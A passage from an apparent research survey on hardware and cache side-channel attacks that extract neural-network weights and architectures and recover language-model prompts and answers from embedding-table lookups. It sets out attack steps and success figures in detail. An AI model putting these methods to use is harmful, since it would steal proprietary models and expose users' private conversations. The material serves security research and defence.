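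The method that isolated weights on the Orin Nano does not work on a language model. With an image classifier, an attacker can set some of the input pixels to zero. A language model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker can choose the tokens but not the numbers. Even if the attacker could hold seven of the eight inputs constant and vary the last, each weight would take up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses. Otherwise, the attacker would have to target the individual steps inside the Tensor Cores, but the researchers could not determine exactly how the hardware performs them.

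They also point out that an attacker may not need every weight. Many developers adapt a public language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a comparatively small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attacker could download the original model and extract only the additional weights. The experiment did not test this, since the three weights it targeted belonged to the public model.

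## Why whole trained networks have not been recovered this way

With weights of 8 bits or more, the attacks on FPGAs and GPUs got no further than the first two layers, and several of the target networks had random rather than trained weights. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device. To test whether better measurements would make this possible, they simulated an attacker with perfect measurements.

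### An attacker with perfect measurements

The researchers simulated the traces instead of recording them from a chip. They ran a network in software and calculated the Hamming weight or Hamming distance for every partial sum, so each trace is a list of these numbers, one for each weight. The attacker knows the architecture and the inputs, and uses standard CPA to choose each weight from the 16-bit floating-point numbers between about −5 and 5. If the attacker chooses a wrong weight, all later predictions use it.

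The main target was a trained network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, about 550,000 weights, and 84.45% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. With 150,000 traces, some of the recovered weights were still wrong. The attack recovered the first layer exactly from relatively few traces, and errors in the last layer also disappeared quickly, but errors in the second and fourth convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer fell much more slowly. When the researchers simulated the same kind of attack on the AES cipher, they recovered the whole key from fewer than ten traces.

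Without noise, more traces should eventually rule out every wrong candidate except those that predict the same signal as the right one for every input. Such candidates are very unlikely with AES, which scrambles its data so that a small change in the key changes many bits of the result. But a neural network multiplies and adds, so a slightly different weight gives a slightly different sum, or the same one after rounding.

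### How rounding hides a weight

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between the numbers a computer can store grow as the numbers get larger. In the 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

The effect is easier to see in a smaller format with three binary digits after the point instead of ten. Between 1 and 2, this format stores 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on. Between 8 and 16 it stores only whole numbers, and between 32 and 64 only multiples of 4. Suppose an attacker must choose between the neighbouring weights 1.125 and 1.25, and the input is 1.

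| Running total before | Exact totals after | Stored totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.625 or 1.75 | 1.625 or 1.75 |
| 8 | 9.125 or 9.25 | 9 in both cases |
| 32 | 33.125 or 33.25 | 32 in both cases |

The two weights leave different numbers in the register when the running total is 0.5, but the same number when it is 8. In the second case, even a perfect measurement of every bit could not distinguish them. When the total is 32, the product disappears, and any positive weight below 2 would give the same result. In the 16-bit format, the product disappears once the total is a few thousand times as large.

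Rounding after multiplication can also erase the difference between two weights. If the input is 1.25, the weights 1 and 1.125 give products of 1.25 and 1.375 in the small format, but the weights 1.75 and 1.875 both give 2.25, because their products are above 2, where representable values are twice as far apart. Weights just below a power of two are therefore harder to recover exactly than weights just above one.

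Qaiss and colleagues counted how often the true weight and its neighbour gave identical results across 10,000 inputs. The products were identical for about 25% of inputs. Rounding during addition raised this to about 50% for the second weight in each sum, and it approached 100% for weights late in a long sum. Each neuron in the first fully connected layer adds up 2,048 products, so the running total is usually much larger than the next product by the end. Only the few traces in which the stored sums differ help the attacker, and some of those sums still have the same number of 1 bits.

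### Less variety in deeper layers

CPA also needs inputs that vary from trace to trace, but a classifier's later layers receive less varied inputs. Two photographs of dogs differ in almost every pixel but should produce similar values in the last layers. ReLU reduces the variation further by setting every negative value to zero. Each weight in a fully connected layer multiplies only one input, so if that input is zero for every photograph, CPA cannot recover the weight, however many traces are collected.

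A convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image, so the attacker can choose which position to attack. Qaiss and colleagues first attacked every weight at one fixed position, as *BarraCUDA* had done. This failed on VGG-11, the 11-layer version of VGG, even with 40,000 traces. They then attacked each weight at the position where its input took the largest number of distinct values, and obtained a copy of the network as accurate as the original.

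Random networks were a poor substitute for trained ones. The researchers filled the eight-layer design with random weights between −5 and 5, the range used in *BarraCUDA*. The values grew from layer to layer until, from the fourth convolutional layer on, they exceeded the largest number the 16-bit format can hold. With the smaller random weights that the PyTorch software library uses before training, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases the data in the deeper layers hardly varied, and with 10,000 traces the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onward, whereas it got much further into the trained network.

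Using ordinary pictures as inputs also led to fewer errors than using random pixels in almost every layer, and the advantage was largest in the deeper layers. An attacker therefore benefits from having pictures of the kind the network was made for.

Depth had a stronger effect than the number of weights.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
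| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with a network's depth. Three networks are too few to establish this, but the layers within VGG-11 followed a similar pattern. The second layer needed about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The number needed for a whole network grew fourfold from 8 layers to 11. At that rate, ResNet-18 would need about two million traces.

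The attack on ResNet-18 worked until the layer before last. The researchers stopped at 200,000 traces because the computing for that run cost more than $5,000. Ten times as many traces might cost $50,000, which a company could well pay for a valuable network. Depth alone would therefore not protect a network of this size against an attacker with perfect measurements.

### When an approximate copy is enough

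An attacker who wants only a working copy of a network does not need to recover every bit. When the signal followed the Hamming distance, a copy of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original, although 150,000 traces were not enough for an exact copy. The attacker needed about 20,000 traces to reach the same accuracy if the signal followed the Hamming weight.

The copies worked because most errors stayed small or disappeared. Rounding keeps the attacker from seeing a weight's last digits, but it also keeps mistakes in those digits from affecting the rest of the network. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in the fourth convolutional layer by the smallest possible step, more than 80% of the running totals were identical again after only a few more additions. ReLU also removes errors, because it turns different negative numbers into zero.

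In their 2024 review, Horváth and colleagues argued that errors in the recovered weights would accumulate from layer to layer, and that even slight errors could make the copy useless. To test this, they added random errors to the weights of trained networks. MobileNet stayed above 77.8% accuracy only if the altered weights had a correlation of more than 0.9994 with the originals.

The two results may be compatible. Horváth and colleagues spread their errors over the weights at random, while CPA on noise-free traces makes most of its mistakes where the wrong weight leads to nearly the same sums. Noisy measurements can produce larger errors in weights that matter, so the older warning may still apply to a real attack.

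One kind of error spoiled a copy even without noise. With 6,000 or 7,000 traces, the attack reversed the signs of weights in the last layer. That layer has ten neurons, one for each kind of picture, and a neuron with reversed signs consistently gets pictures of its kind wrong. An attacker can detect this with a few labelled pictures and correct the signs. Sign errors can also occur in earlier layers of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, but these weaken the correlations in the next layer, so the researchers could find and correct them without labels.

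Approximate copies are also useful for making adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes. These work best when the attacker designs them on the victim network itself, but those designed on the 5,000-trace copy fooled the victim about as often.

An attacker who recovers only some of the layers can keep those and train the rest. The attacker can tell where the method starts to fail because the best candidate for each weight no longer stands out from the others. In tests on all three networks, each additional recovered layer tended to reduce the number of labelled images needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples made on these partly recovered networks also worked better than those made on a substitute trained from scratch.

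### Adding realistic noise

The researchers then added random noise to the simulated traces. With noise at 4 times the signal from one flipped bit, a typical level, recovering a working copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces, 40 times as many as without noise. At 8 times the signal it took about 400,000, and at 16 times 800,000 traces were not enough.

To find out how much noise a real attack faces, they simulated *BarraCUDA*'s setting, using 12.24 million traces and a version of EfficientNet with random weights and inputs. As in the original experiment, the attacker was given the true values of all earlier weights when attacking each new one. Noise of 850 units gave results consistent with what the *BarraCUDA* team had told them. At that level, the attack recovered 85.76% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76.39% of the 288 weights in the second, counting a weight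 as recovered only if every bit was correct.

In another experiment, the noise and number of traces stayed the same, but the target was a trained EfficientNet-B0 processing ordinary pictures, and the attacker had to rely on their own earlier results. Accuracy fell to 33.9% in the first layer and 1.74% in the second. Accuracy in the first layer of the eight-layer network was similar, at 38.3%.

The two tests differed in several conditions, so they do not show how much of the drop came from the trained weights and how much from the attacker's own mistakes. But a real attacker would face both. The number of traces that CPA needs usually grows with the square of the noise. Raising the noise from 16 units to 850 would then multiply the number of traces by about 2,800, to more than two billion for the eight-layer network. *BarraCUDA* took ten days to record 20 million traces, so two billion would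 take almost three years at that rate.

A better attack might need fewer traces. The simulated attacker uses one position in the image for each weight, while *Kraken* combined up to three moments at which the chip used the same weight. The researchers also estimated the noise level from success rates, because they could not calculate it directly from *BarraCUDA*'s published material. Qaiss and colleagues still think that better equipment and more traces are unlikely to be enough, and that recovering a whole network will take new techniques.

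The researchers did not test networks that use integers, which they say may be easier to attack. They chose 16-bit floating-point numbers because large language models commonly use them, but many accelerators in cameras and similar devices work with 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding as long as the total fits in the register, so two neighbouring weights always give different sums unless the input is zero. The lack of variety in deeper layers would remain. It is therefore still unknown whether whole networks can be recovered from many of the devices that an attacker can most easily buy and open.

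### Reading the product instead of the sum

An attacker who can detect each product before the chip adds it to the total avoids the largest source of rounding. Fillo and colleagues did this in a profiled attack on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller and recovered all 32 bits of one weight.

They made their Hamming-weight templates from 50,000 traces of a board whose weights they could set, and changed all the weights at random every 100 traces. Because the other weights kept changing, the templates did not depend on any particular network.

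The search for the unknown weight then had three stages:

1. Test 40,001 values between −2 and 2, spaced 0.0001 apart, using only the first 17 bits of each product, and keep the best six.
2. Search more finely around each of the six, using 23 bits, and keep the best result.
3. Compare 22,550 individual numbers using all 32 bits. These include the nearest neighbours of that result, the same numbers multiplied or divided by powers of two, and their negatives.

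The early stages ignore the last digits because a candidate that is only close to the true weight predicts them no better than chance.

The attack shows that a floating-point weight can be recovered exactly. But the target was the first weight in the network, the attacker chose its input, and Fillo and colleagues profiled and attacked the same board. The chip ran at only 7.37 MHz and carried out each multiplication as a series of software steps, which gave the attacker five separate moments to measure. An accelerator may multiply and add in one step without storing the product.

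### Solving for weights from ReLU states

Another approach needs only one fact about each neuron: whether its ReLU is on, passing the total through, or off, giving zero. At the input where a neuron switches between the two states, its total is exactly zero, so

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b = 0

where b is the bias. The attacker knows the inputs, so each switching point gives an equation for the weights.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −3. The attacker finds that it switches at the inputs (2, 1) and (3, 3). They set the first weight to 1 and get 2 + w₂ + b = 0 and 3 + 3w₂ + b = 0, so w₂ is −0.5 and b is −1.5. All three numbers are half their true values. Halving a ReLU's input halves its output, so the attacker can compensate by doubling the next layer's weights on this neuron's output. They still need the correct sign, because a neuron with reversed signs would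 be on when it should be off.

*Leaky Nets* (2021) describes an early version of this method, which finds the inputs at which a neuron's total crosses zero and calculates each weight relative to a reference weight. Cryptographers had developed similar methods that use only a network's outputs, but a side channel can show which neuron has switched, which outputs do not show directly.

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, read the states from the electromagnetic emissions of a Cortex-M7 microcontroller. Its ReLU always took the same time, as *Leaky Nets* recommends. But the program copied the input's sign bit into all 32 bits of a word, so the word was either all ones or all zeros, a much larger difference than the single bits CPA often has to detect. The researchers sorted the recordings into two groups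 by similarity, without profiling a copy of the device.

To find a switching point, the attacker starts with one input that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off. They test the midpoint, keep the half in which the neuron switches, and repeat. As with CPA, they work through the network layer by layer. The last layer has no ReLU, so Coqueret and colleagues trained a substitute for it on random inputs labelled by the original network.

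In tests on 12 neurons, a single trace revealed the right state 85.9% of the time. Finding one switching point took about 40 readings, and a single mistake can spoil it, so at that accuracy only 0.2% of the points would be right. Taking the majority result from 13 traces would raise the accuracy of each reading to 99.9%, and 96.1% of the points would then be right.

Coqueret and colleagues assumed that every reading was correct from one trace when they reported how well they could recover whole networks. Under that assumption, their copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters gave the same answer as the original on 93.2% of 10,000 test pictures. For a shortened MobileNetV1 with 5,234 parameters, the figure was 88.4%. Recovering the larger network took about 67 million queries, and recovering the smaller one took about 400,000. At 13 traces per query, the attacks would need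 roughly 870 million and five million traces, and some switching points would still be wrong.

Small errors also grew from layer to layer. In the shortened MobileNetV1, the largest error in a weight rose from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. But when the researchers combined the recovered hidden layers with the original's last layer, the resulting network agreed with the original 99.56% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from the substitute last layer.

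These networks used 32-bit numbers, and a simulated attack on a 64-bit version gave much smaller errors. Errors would probably be larger with the 16-bit numbers that Qaiss and colleagues studied or with 8-bit integers, but Coqueret and colleagues tested neither. They also leave open whether an attacker could read ReLU states on GPUs, TPUs and FPGAs, which process many neurons at once.

The side channel let Coqueret and colleagues handle pooling layers, which earlier output-based attacks could not. That advantage has since narrowed, since *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites several papers from that year on extracting convolutional networks by cryptanalysis, including networks with max pooling.

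*Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel* (Zhang, Ding and Fei, 2023) showed that an Intel processor's energy counter can also reveal ReLU states. The victim network ran in an SGX enclave, a protected area meant to keep a program secret even from the operating system. Linux's restriction on reading the counter does not prevent this attack, because the attacker controls the operating system.

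The counter updated only about every 50 microseconds, far too slowly to show a single ReLU operation. Zhang and colleagues therefore used interruptions to make the processor repeat the same operation ten million times. One reading gave the wrong state in 7% to 10% of cases, and averaging three readings reduced this to 0.1%. They could also calculate the weights leading out of a neuron by comparing how the network's numerical outputs responded to small changes when that neuron was on and when it was off.

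For a small network with five layers of neurons, this took at most about 2,000 queries, compared with 228,000 for an earlier attack that used only outputs. The researchers also recovered LeNet-5, which has 44,426 parameters, and their copy classified all 10,000 test digits the same way as the original.

The attack is slower than its query count suggests. Each reading in the enclave used about 1,350 joules, which the processor would take about 20 seconds to consume at its rated power of 65 watts. LeNet-5 needed up to 122,000 queries, so reading just one neuron three times per query would take about three months. The method also needs the states of the other neurons.

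## Cache attacks on the processor that runs or feeds the model

A cache attack needs only an ordinary program on the victim's machine that times its own memory accesses, with no probe or energy counter. Researchers have used such attacks to recover the architecture of image classifiers running on a CPU. They have also recovered language models' input and output text, even when a GPU does most of the arithmetic. The hardware cache used in these attacks is different from a language model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from text the model has already processed. The key-value cache has its own timing leaks, which *CacheSolidarity* (2026) aims to prevent.

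### What the attacker shares and what they time

On a typical Intel chip, each core has its own small first-level (L1) and second-level caches, and all the cores share a larger last-level cache. Data moves in and out of these caches in lines of 64 bytes. The address of a line determines its cache set, a small group of places where the line can be stored.

Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the victim to share memory, such as a software library that both use. Operating systems commonly keep one copy of a library in memory and let every program read it. The attacker removes one line of this shared copy from the cache, waits briefly, then reads the line and times the read. A fast read means the victim used the line during the wait, which brought it back into the cache. In tests by Yan and colleagues, these fast reads took fewer than 75 clock cycles.

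Prime+Probe requires a shared cache but no shared memory. The attacker fills a cache set with their own data, waits, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means that another program has used an address in the same set and pushed out some of the attacker's data. Prime+Probe is noisier than Flush+Reload, and it reveals less because many addresses belong to each set. But it works in more places, because Flush+Reload between cloud customers would depend on page deduplication, which merges identical pieces of different programs' memory, and most cloud providers turn this off for security.

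A spy program that uses the last-level cache can run on any core of the victim's chip, but one that uses the L1 cache has to run on the same core as the victim. Sharing a core is possible because many cores run two programs at once.

### How a layer becomes a matrix multiplication

Cache Telepathy, an attack by Yan and colleagues, works because the matrix sizes in the GEMM routine depend on the layer's settings.

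For a convolutional layer, the software writes out the weights of each kernel as one row of a filter matrix. It then copies each patch of the image that a kernel will cover into a column of a second matrix. Multiplying the two matrices gives the layer's output, with one row for each kernel. The filter matrix therefore has

rows = C_out and columns = C_in · R²

where C_out is the number of kernels, C_in the number of input channels and R the width of a kernel.

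The first layer of VGG-16, a version of VGG with 16 layers of weights, has 64 kernels, each 3 pixels wide, 3 pixels high and 3 channels deep. Each kernel has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, so the filter matrix has 64 rows and 27 columns. An attacker who knew the size of this matrix would know the number of kernels, which is the number of rows. The attacker could also work out R, the width and height of each kernel. The picture has three colour channels, so 27 = 3R² and R = 3.

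The second layer also has 64 kernels, but its input has 64 channels, one from each kernel of the first layer. Its filter matrix has 576 columns, and 576 = 64R² again gives R = 3. The attacker can repeat this calculation for later layers because each layer's kernel count is the next layer's channel count.

The number of patches gives the size of the layer's output. If it falls to a quarter from one layer to the next, the image's width and height have halved. Either a pooling layer or a stride of two could cause this, and the attacker can't tell which. In a fully connected layer, the number of rows in the weight matrix gives the number of neurons that feed into the layer. The software processes a whole batch of images with one multiplication in a fully connected layer, but a convolutional layer needs one multiplication per image. The number of consecutive identical multiplications therefore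 reveals the batch size.

### Counting blocks

A large matrix does not fit in the cache, so the library divides it into blocks and copies each one into a buffer before multiplying. The block sizes are public in OpenBLAS, a widely used open-source library. On Yan and colleagues' machine, the block sizes were 512 for the number of patches and 256 for the number of columns in the filter matrix.

The attacker checks one line of code in each of the library's two copying functions every 2,000 clock cycles. Each call to either function shows up as a burst of activity. The order and number of bursts reveal how many times each of the library's loops has run, and therefore how many blocks lie along each side of the matrices.

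The last blocks are usually smaller than the others. OpenBLAS makes the final two equal in size, and the attacker estimates that size from the time they take:

columns = (number of blocks − 2) · 256 + 2 · (t_small / t_normal) · 256

where t_small is the time for one of the last two blocks and t_normal the time for a full one. VGG-16's second layer has 576 columns, which OpenBLAS would divide into blocks of 256, 160 and 160. If each of the smaller blocks takes 62.5% as long as the full one, the formula gives 256 + 2 · 0.625 · 256 = 576.

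If there are only one or two blocks, the attacker has no full block for comparison and learns only a range. The first layer's 27 columns fall well below this limit of 512, so the attacker could not measure them exactly, and any kernel up to 13 pixels wide would fit the range. The attacker can count kernels more precisely because the library copies that side of the matrix in strips of 24 kernels. Eleven strips, for example, mean between 241 and 264 kernels. Yan and colleagues assumed that the number was a multiple of 64, which leaves 256.

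Similar reasoning can turn a rough measurement into an exact setting. For one layer of ResNet-50, the attack measured 3,072 patches, although the true number was 3,136. For the next layer, it found only that the number was between 524 and 1,536. The width and height must shrink by a whole-number factor, and only a factor of two fits that range, because it divides the patch count by four, to 768. The factor was correct even though both patch counts were slightly wrong.

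ResNet also has shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The addition lengthens the pause before the next multiplication, so the attacker can look for a long pause to find where a shortcut ends. The two outputs must be the same size, so the attacker can then look for an earlier layer whose output matches in size. This worked in the early part of ResNet-50, but in the later parts the matrices were too small for the pauses to be informative.

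Prime+Probe recordings contained false bursts. Yan and colleagues removed most of them by discarding bursts that were too short or came at irregular intervals, since the library calls its copying functions at a steady pace.

### From trillions of candidates to sixteen

Yan and colleagues measured success by the number of architectures that remained possible after the attack. They tested OpenBLAS and MKL, Intel's closed-source library. To find MKL's block sizes, they gradually enlarged a test matrix until the number of loops increased by one.

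| Library and method | Candidates for VGG-16 | Candidates for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Over 5.4 × 10¹² | Over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either method | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The last figure for ResNet-50 is so large because MKL handles small matrices in a single loop without copying, and Prime+Probe could not extract useful information from that loop.

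The starting figures depend on what the attacker already knows. Yan and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the number and types of layers. They allowed 11 kernel widths and 32 kernel counts, or 352 combinations for each convolutional layer. They counted only VGG-16's five distinct layers, because the others repeat them, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², possibilities. The final figure of 16 covers the same five layers. The search would exclude a network with 96 kernels in a layer, because 96 is not one of the 32 allowed counts.

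An attacker still has to train each candidate to find the right one. Yan and colleagues estimated that each would take two days to train on a rented GPU, at about $3 an hour. That comes to about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and $884,000 for 6,144. The attack does not recover weights or biases, because the multiplication routine goes through the same steps whatever numbers the matrices contain, so the attacker would also need suitable training data.

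The attacker can tell ReLU from sigmoid or tanh by checking whether the program uses the standard mathematics library, but cannot tell sigmoid from tanh this way.

Yan and colleagues had cloud services in mind, but they ran the attacker and a single-threaded victim as two programs under the same operating system on a four-core workstation. They expected the attack to work elsewhere because others had demonstrated both cache techniques on many machines, but they did not test it across separate virtual machines or on a busy server.

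### Watching the framework instead of the arithmetic

At about the same time, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, tried a simpler approach called DeepRecon. Developers usually build networks with a framework such as Google's TensorFlow, which has separate functions for convolutions, pooling, ReLUs and other steps. They used Flush+Reload to monitor calls to ten of these functions, which reveals the order of the network's layers. The attacker's program, which could be hidden in a browser extension, does not need to query the network and can wait for somebody else to use it.

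The attack was fairly accurate from a single run. VGG-19 makes 62 of the calls that reveal its architecture, and the average counts from ten runs differed from the true ones by a total of 1.1. For ResNet-50, which makes 173 calls, the difference was 2.3. Averaging can hide errors, because a call missed in one run can cancel out a false one in another. Hong and colleagues also give higher figures of 2.6 and 3.1, which may come from counting the mistakes in each run separately.

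DeepRecon reveals the number and order of the layers but not their sizes, so an attacker has to recognise a known design. Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on 650 recordings, 50 from each of 13 published networks. They report 100% accuracy for the best classifier, but the average over five rounds of testing was 90.5%. The average was 99.4% when the classifiers only had to name the network's family, such as VGG or ResNet. These classifiers can only choose from the networks they were trained on.

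Recognising a public network can still be valuable because many developers download one and retrain only its last few layers. An attacker who identifies the original can download it and get most of the retrained model's weights. An attacker who also monitors the training can tell how many layers are being updated from calls to another TensorFlow function.

Hong and colleagues argue that the attack works whatever hardware does the arithmetic, because the functions belong to a part of TensorFlow that every version uses. Their tests ran on a machine with an Intel laptop processor. They also changed the inputs and weights to see whether different lines of TensorFlow's multiplication code would run, but the same lines ran every time. They suggest that no cache attack that watches a network's code can recover these values directly.

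### Networks compiled into their own programs

Cache Telepathy and DeepRecon depend on the victim using a library that the attacker can study. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that don't use such a library because a deep-learning compiler, such as TVM or Glow, has turned each one into a standalone program with its own code for each layer.

This defeats the earlier attacks. Flush+Reload does not work because the attacker has no copy of the code in shared memory. The program also has no standard multiplication routine whose functions the attacker could find in advance. The attacker could build a similar network and compare its cache activity with the victim's, but this is unreliable because the compiler may produce very different code for the same layer in two networks.

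But the compiler's optimisations create a new signal. To make good use of the cache, the compiler splits each layer's loops into blocks. For instance, it might process a convolution's 128 input channels in 16 groups of eight and its 256 output channels in eight groups of 32. The best split depends on the layer's settings, so each kind of layer produces its own pattern of memory accesses and repeats it a certain number of times.

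Liu and colleagues recorded these patterns with Prime+Probe on 64 cache sets, then analysed them in three steps:

1. A neural network reduces a piece of the recording to a short list of numbers. It has learned from examples to give similar lists for two recordings of the same layer and different lists for different layers.
2. A second network finds where the pattern starts again. It has learned to reproduce ordinary stretches of a recording, so it makes unusually large errors at the boundaries.
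3. The attacker looks up the pattern and the number of repetitions in a database of known layers and chooses the closest match.

For this profiled attack, Liu and colleagues collected 372 layers from 30 public image classifiers and kept VGG-16 and ResNet-18 out of the training data. They compiled each of these two models with TVM and with Glow to get four test programs. Through the L1 cache, the attack identified 81.3% to 95.2% of the layer types and 71.9% to 96.2% of the settings.

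The last-level cache gave better results than the L1 cache, although it is slower to measure and usually harder to attack. The attack identified every layer type and setting in three of the programs. In the fourth, ResNet-18 compiled with TVM, it identified 95.2% of the types and 92.6% of the settings. The L1 cache was less useful because some of Glow's code read enough data between measurements to fill it, so every set looked busy. The last-level cache is too large for this to happen.

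These percentages come from a small test, with 21 layers counted in VGG-16 and 23 in ResNet-18, so one mistake changes the score by four or five percentage points. The attack also cannot correctly identify a layer whose settings are missing from the database. It does not trace the connections between layers, but checking which outputs fit which inputs reduced the possible arrangements from more than ten million to 16 for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18.

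*DeepCache* can reveal how the compiler has rearranged the weights in memory, but it does not recover the weights either. An attacker who obtained the raw bytes another way would need to know this arrangement to put the weights back in order.

### Reading a language model's text

A neural network's multiplication code accesses the same addresses whatever numbers it processes, but a language model also looks up each token's row of numbers in a large embedding table. The row's address depends on the token, so a cache attack can reveal the token.

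In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *DeepTheft*, used Flush+Reload to monitor every row of the table. The rows are easy to tell apart because each spans many cache lines, so the attacker can choose a line that belongs to only one token. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, a row contains 4,096 16-bit numbers, which fill 128 cache lines.

The attacker accesses the table through the model's file. Programs that run language models locally usually map this file into memory instead of making their own copy. If the spy program opens the same file, even for reading only, the operating system gives both programs the same copy in memory.

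The attack recovers both sides of a conversation because the model feeds each token it writes back into itself to produce the next one. The model reads the user's prompt first, usually in one large batch, which appears as a dense burst of lookups. It then looks up the answer's tokens one at a time, at about a hundred a second in one of the researchers' recordings. The attacker can therefore use the timing to find where the prompt ends and to put the answer's tokens in order, but recovers the prompt's tokens out of order.

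The attack usually still works when a GPU runs the model's other layers. Looking up a row takes very little computing, so most of these programs leave it to the CPU. The researchers tried ten programs, including Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio. The attack worked on all ten when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine when it used a GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which performs the lookup on the GPU.

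### Restoring the order and the missing words

The recordings contained false tokens and missed some real ones, partly because the processor predicts what a program will read next and loads it into the cache early. On a recent Intel chip, this produced more than five million false signals a second until Gao, Hu and colleagues changed how their program stored the addresses it was checking.

The researchers used the timing of the lookups to remove much of the remaining noise. Real lookups come at nearly regular intervals, while false ones are spread at random, so an unusually long gap suggests a missing token and an unusually short one suggests a false token. The researchers trained a language model to make these corrections from the tokens and their timing. They created the training examples from ordinary text by spacing the words at regular times, deleting some words and inserting others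 at random, so they did not need recordings from the victim.

A second model put the prompt's tokens back in order, using the recovered answer as a guide because answers often repeat parts of the question. The researchers tested the whole attack on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Falcon3, Mistral and Phi-3.5-mini, which each have about 3 to 10 billion weights.

| Average result | Answer | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
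| Length in tokens | 165 | 24 |
| Similarity of the characters | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Similarity of the meaning | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Counted as a success | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The abstract gives the two figures for meaning the other way round.

Character similarity depends on how many corrections are needed to turn the recovered text into the original. To score similarity of meaning, the researchers used another language model to convert both texts into lists of numbers and compared the lists. They counted an attack as successful if the meaning score was above 0.77, a threshold they chose after asking 100 people whether a sample of recovered sentences captured the private content of the originals.

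The success rate for prompts overstates how much the prompt's tokens help. In a separate test, the researchers gave the second model only the recovered answer, and it still succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 99.7% when it also had the tokens. The answer alone is therefore often enough to guess the subject of the question. The tokens made a larger difference to character similarity, which rose from 55.2% to 76.2%.

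Much more of the answer came directly from the cache. Joining the detected tokens without the correcting model lowered character similarity by only about ten percentage points. Long prompts were the hardest to reconstruct because the number of possible token orders grows so quickly with length. For prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens, average character similarity was only 32% to 34%, though similarity in meaning stayed above 92%.

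The attacker has to get a program onto the victim's computer. The program needs no special privileges and does not have to interact with the language model, but it must be able to read the model's file or share memory through page deduplication. The attack worked on three generations of Intel processors, on both Windows and Linux, and when the language model ran inside a Docker container.

### When the attacker cannot share the model's file

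Gao, Hu and colleagues considered using Prime+Probe when there is no shared memory, but pointed out that each cache set would correspond to many tokens. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity in *Detokenization Leaks* (2026). They targeted a different table, which the software uses to turn each token the model produces back into text. This lookup normally happens on the CPU, even when the embedding table is on the GPU.

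The victim's copy of the table is private, but the code that reads it belongs to a shared library. The attacker uses Flush+Reload on the code to detect when a lookup is about to happen, then immediately uses Prime+Probe to see which part of the L1 cache the lookup affects. In a test with 1.2 million simulated lookups, Flush+Reload detected 97.7% of them with no false alarms.

The second step only narrows the token down to a large group of candidates. The L1 cache has 64 sets, so each set corresponds to about 500 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, or about 2,000 in a vocabulary of 128,000 like Llama 3's. A classifier that tried to identify the token from a single reading was right less than 1% of the time.

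Weiss and colleagues therefore used the sequence of readings. They sorted the readings into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate the sequence of group numbers into text. Each group number could stand for hundreds of words, but few of the possible word combinations make sensible sentences. The model works on 32 tokens at a time and uses the text it has just recovered as context for the next part.

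Another language model judged whether the recovered answers meant the same as the originals. It accepted about 56% to 87% of full answers from a general collection of conversations, depending on the victim's set-up, and 78% to 93% from a medical one. However, the medical answers scored lower on the numerical measure of similarity, at 61% to 76% compared with 76% to 87% for the general ones. The judge may have accepted answers that got the topic right but differed in detail. The training and test answers also came from the same collections, so the translating model had already been trained on text with similar style and subjects.

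This attack requires less of the victim's software than the previous one but more of the attacker. The spy program has to run on the same core as the victim. It also has to query the language model beforehand to learn which readings go with which tokens, with either 250 specially designed requests or about 7,650 ordinary ones. In Hugging Face's library, the table's position in memory can change each time the program starts, and if it does, the attacker would have to repeat this preparation.

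All these attacks observe memory accesses by the CPU. On some chips, a program on the CPU can also observe the GPU's. The CPU and GPU of Apple's M1 share a system-level cache, and Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out in *SLAC* how memory addresses map to its 4,096 sets. Their program fills the cache from the CPU, waits for the GPU to complete a step, and counts how much of the program's data the GPU has pushed out of each set. It then subtracts the counts measured during a similar step without the secret lookups, which removes most of the background activity.

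The attack recovered up to 94.8% of keywords in the input and up to 88.9% of the output from two small language models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium. The spy program needed no GPU access or special privileges. Moving a lookup from the CPU to the GPU, which stopped Gao, Hu and colleagues' attack on Transformers, may therefore not be enough when they share a cache.

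## Memory traffic and shared GPUs

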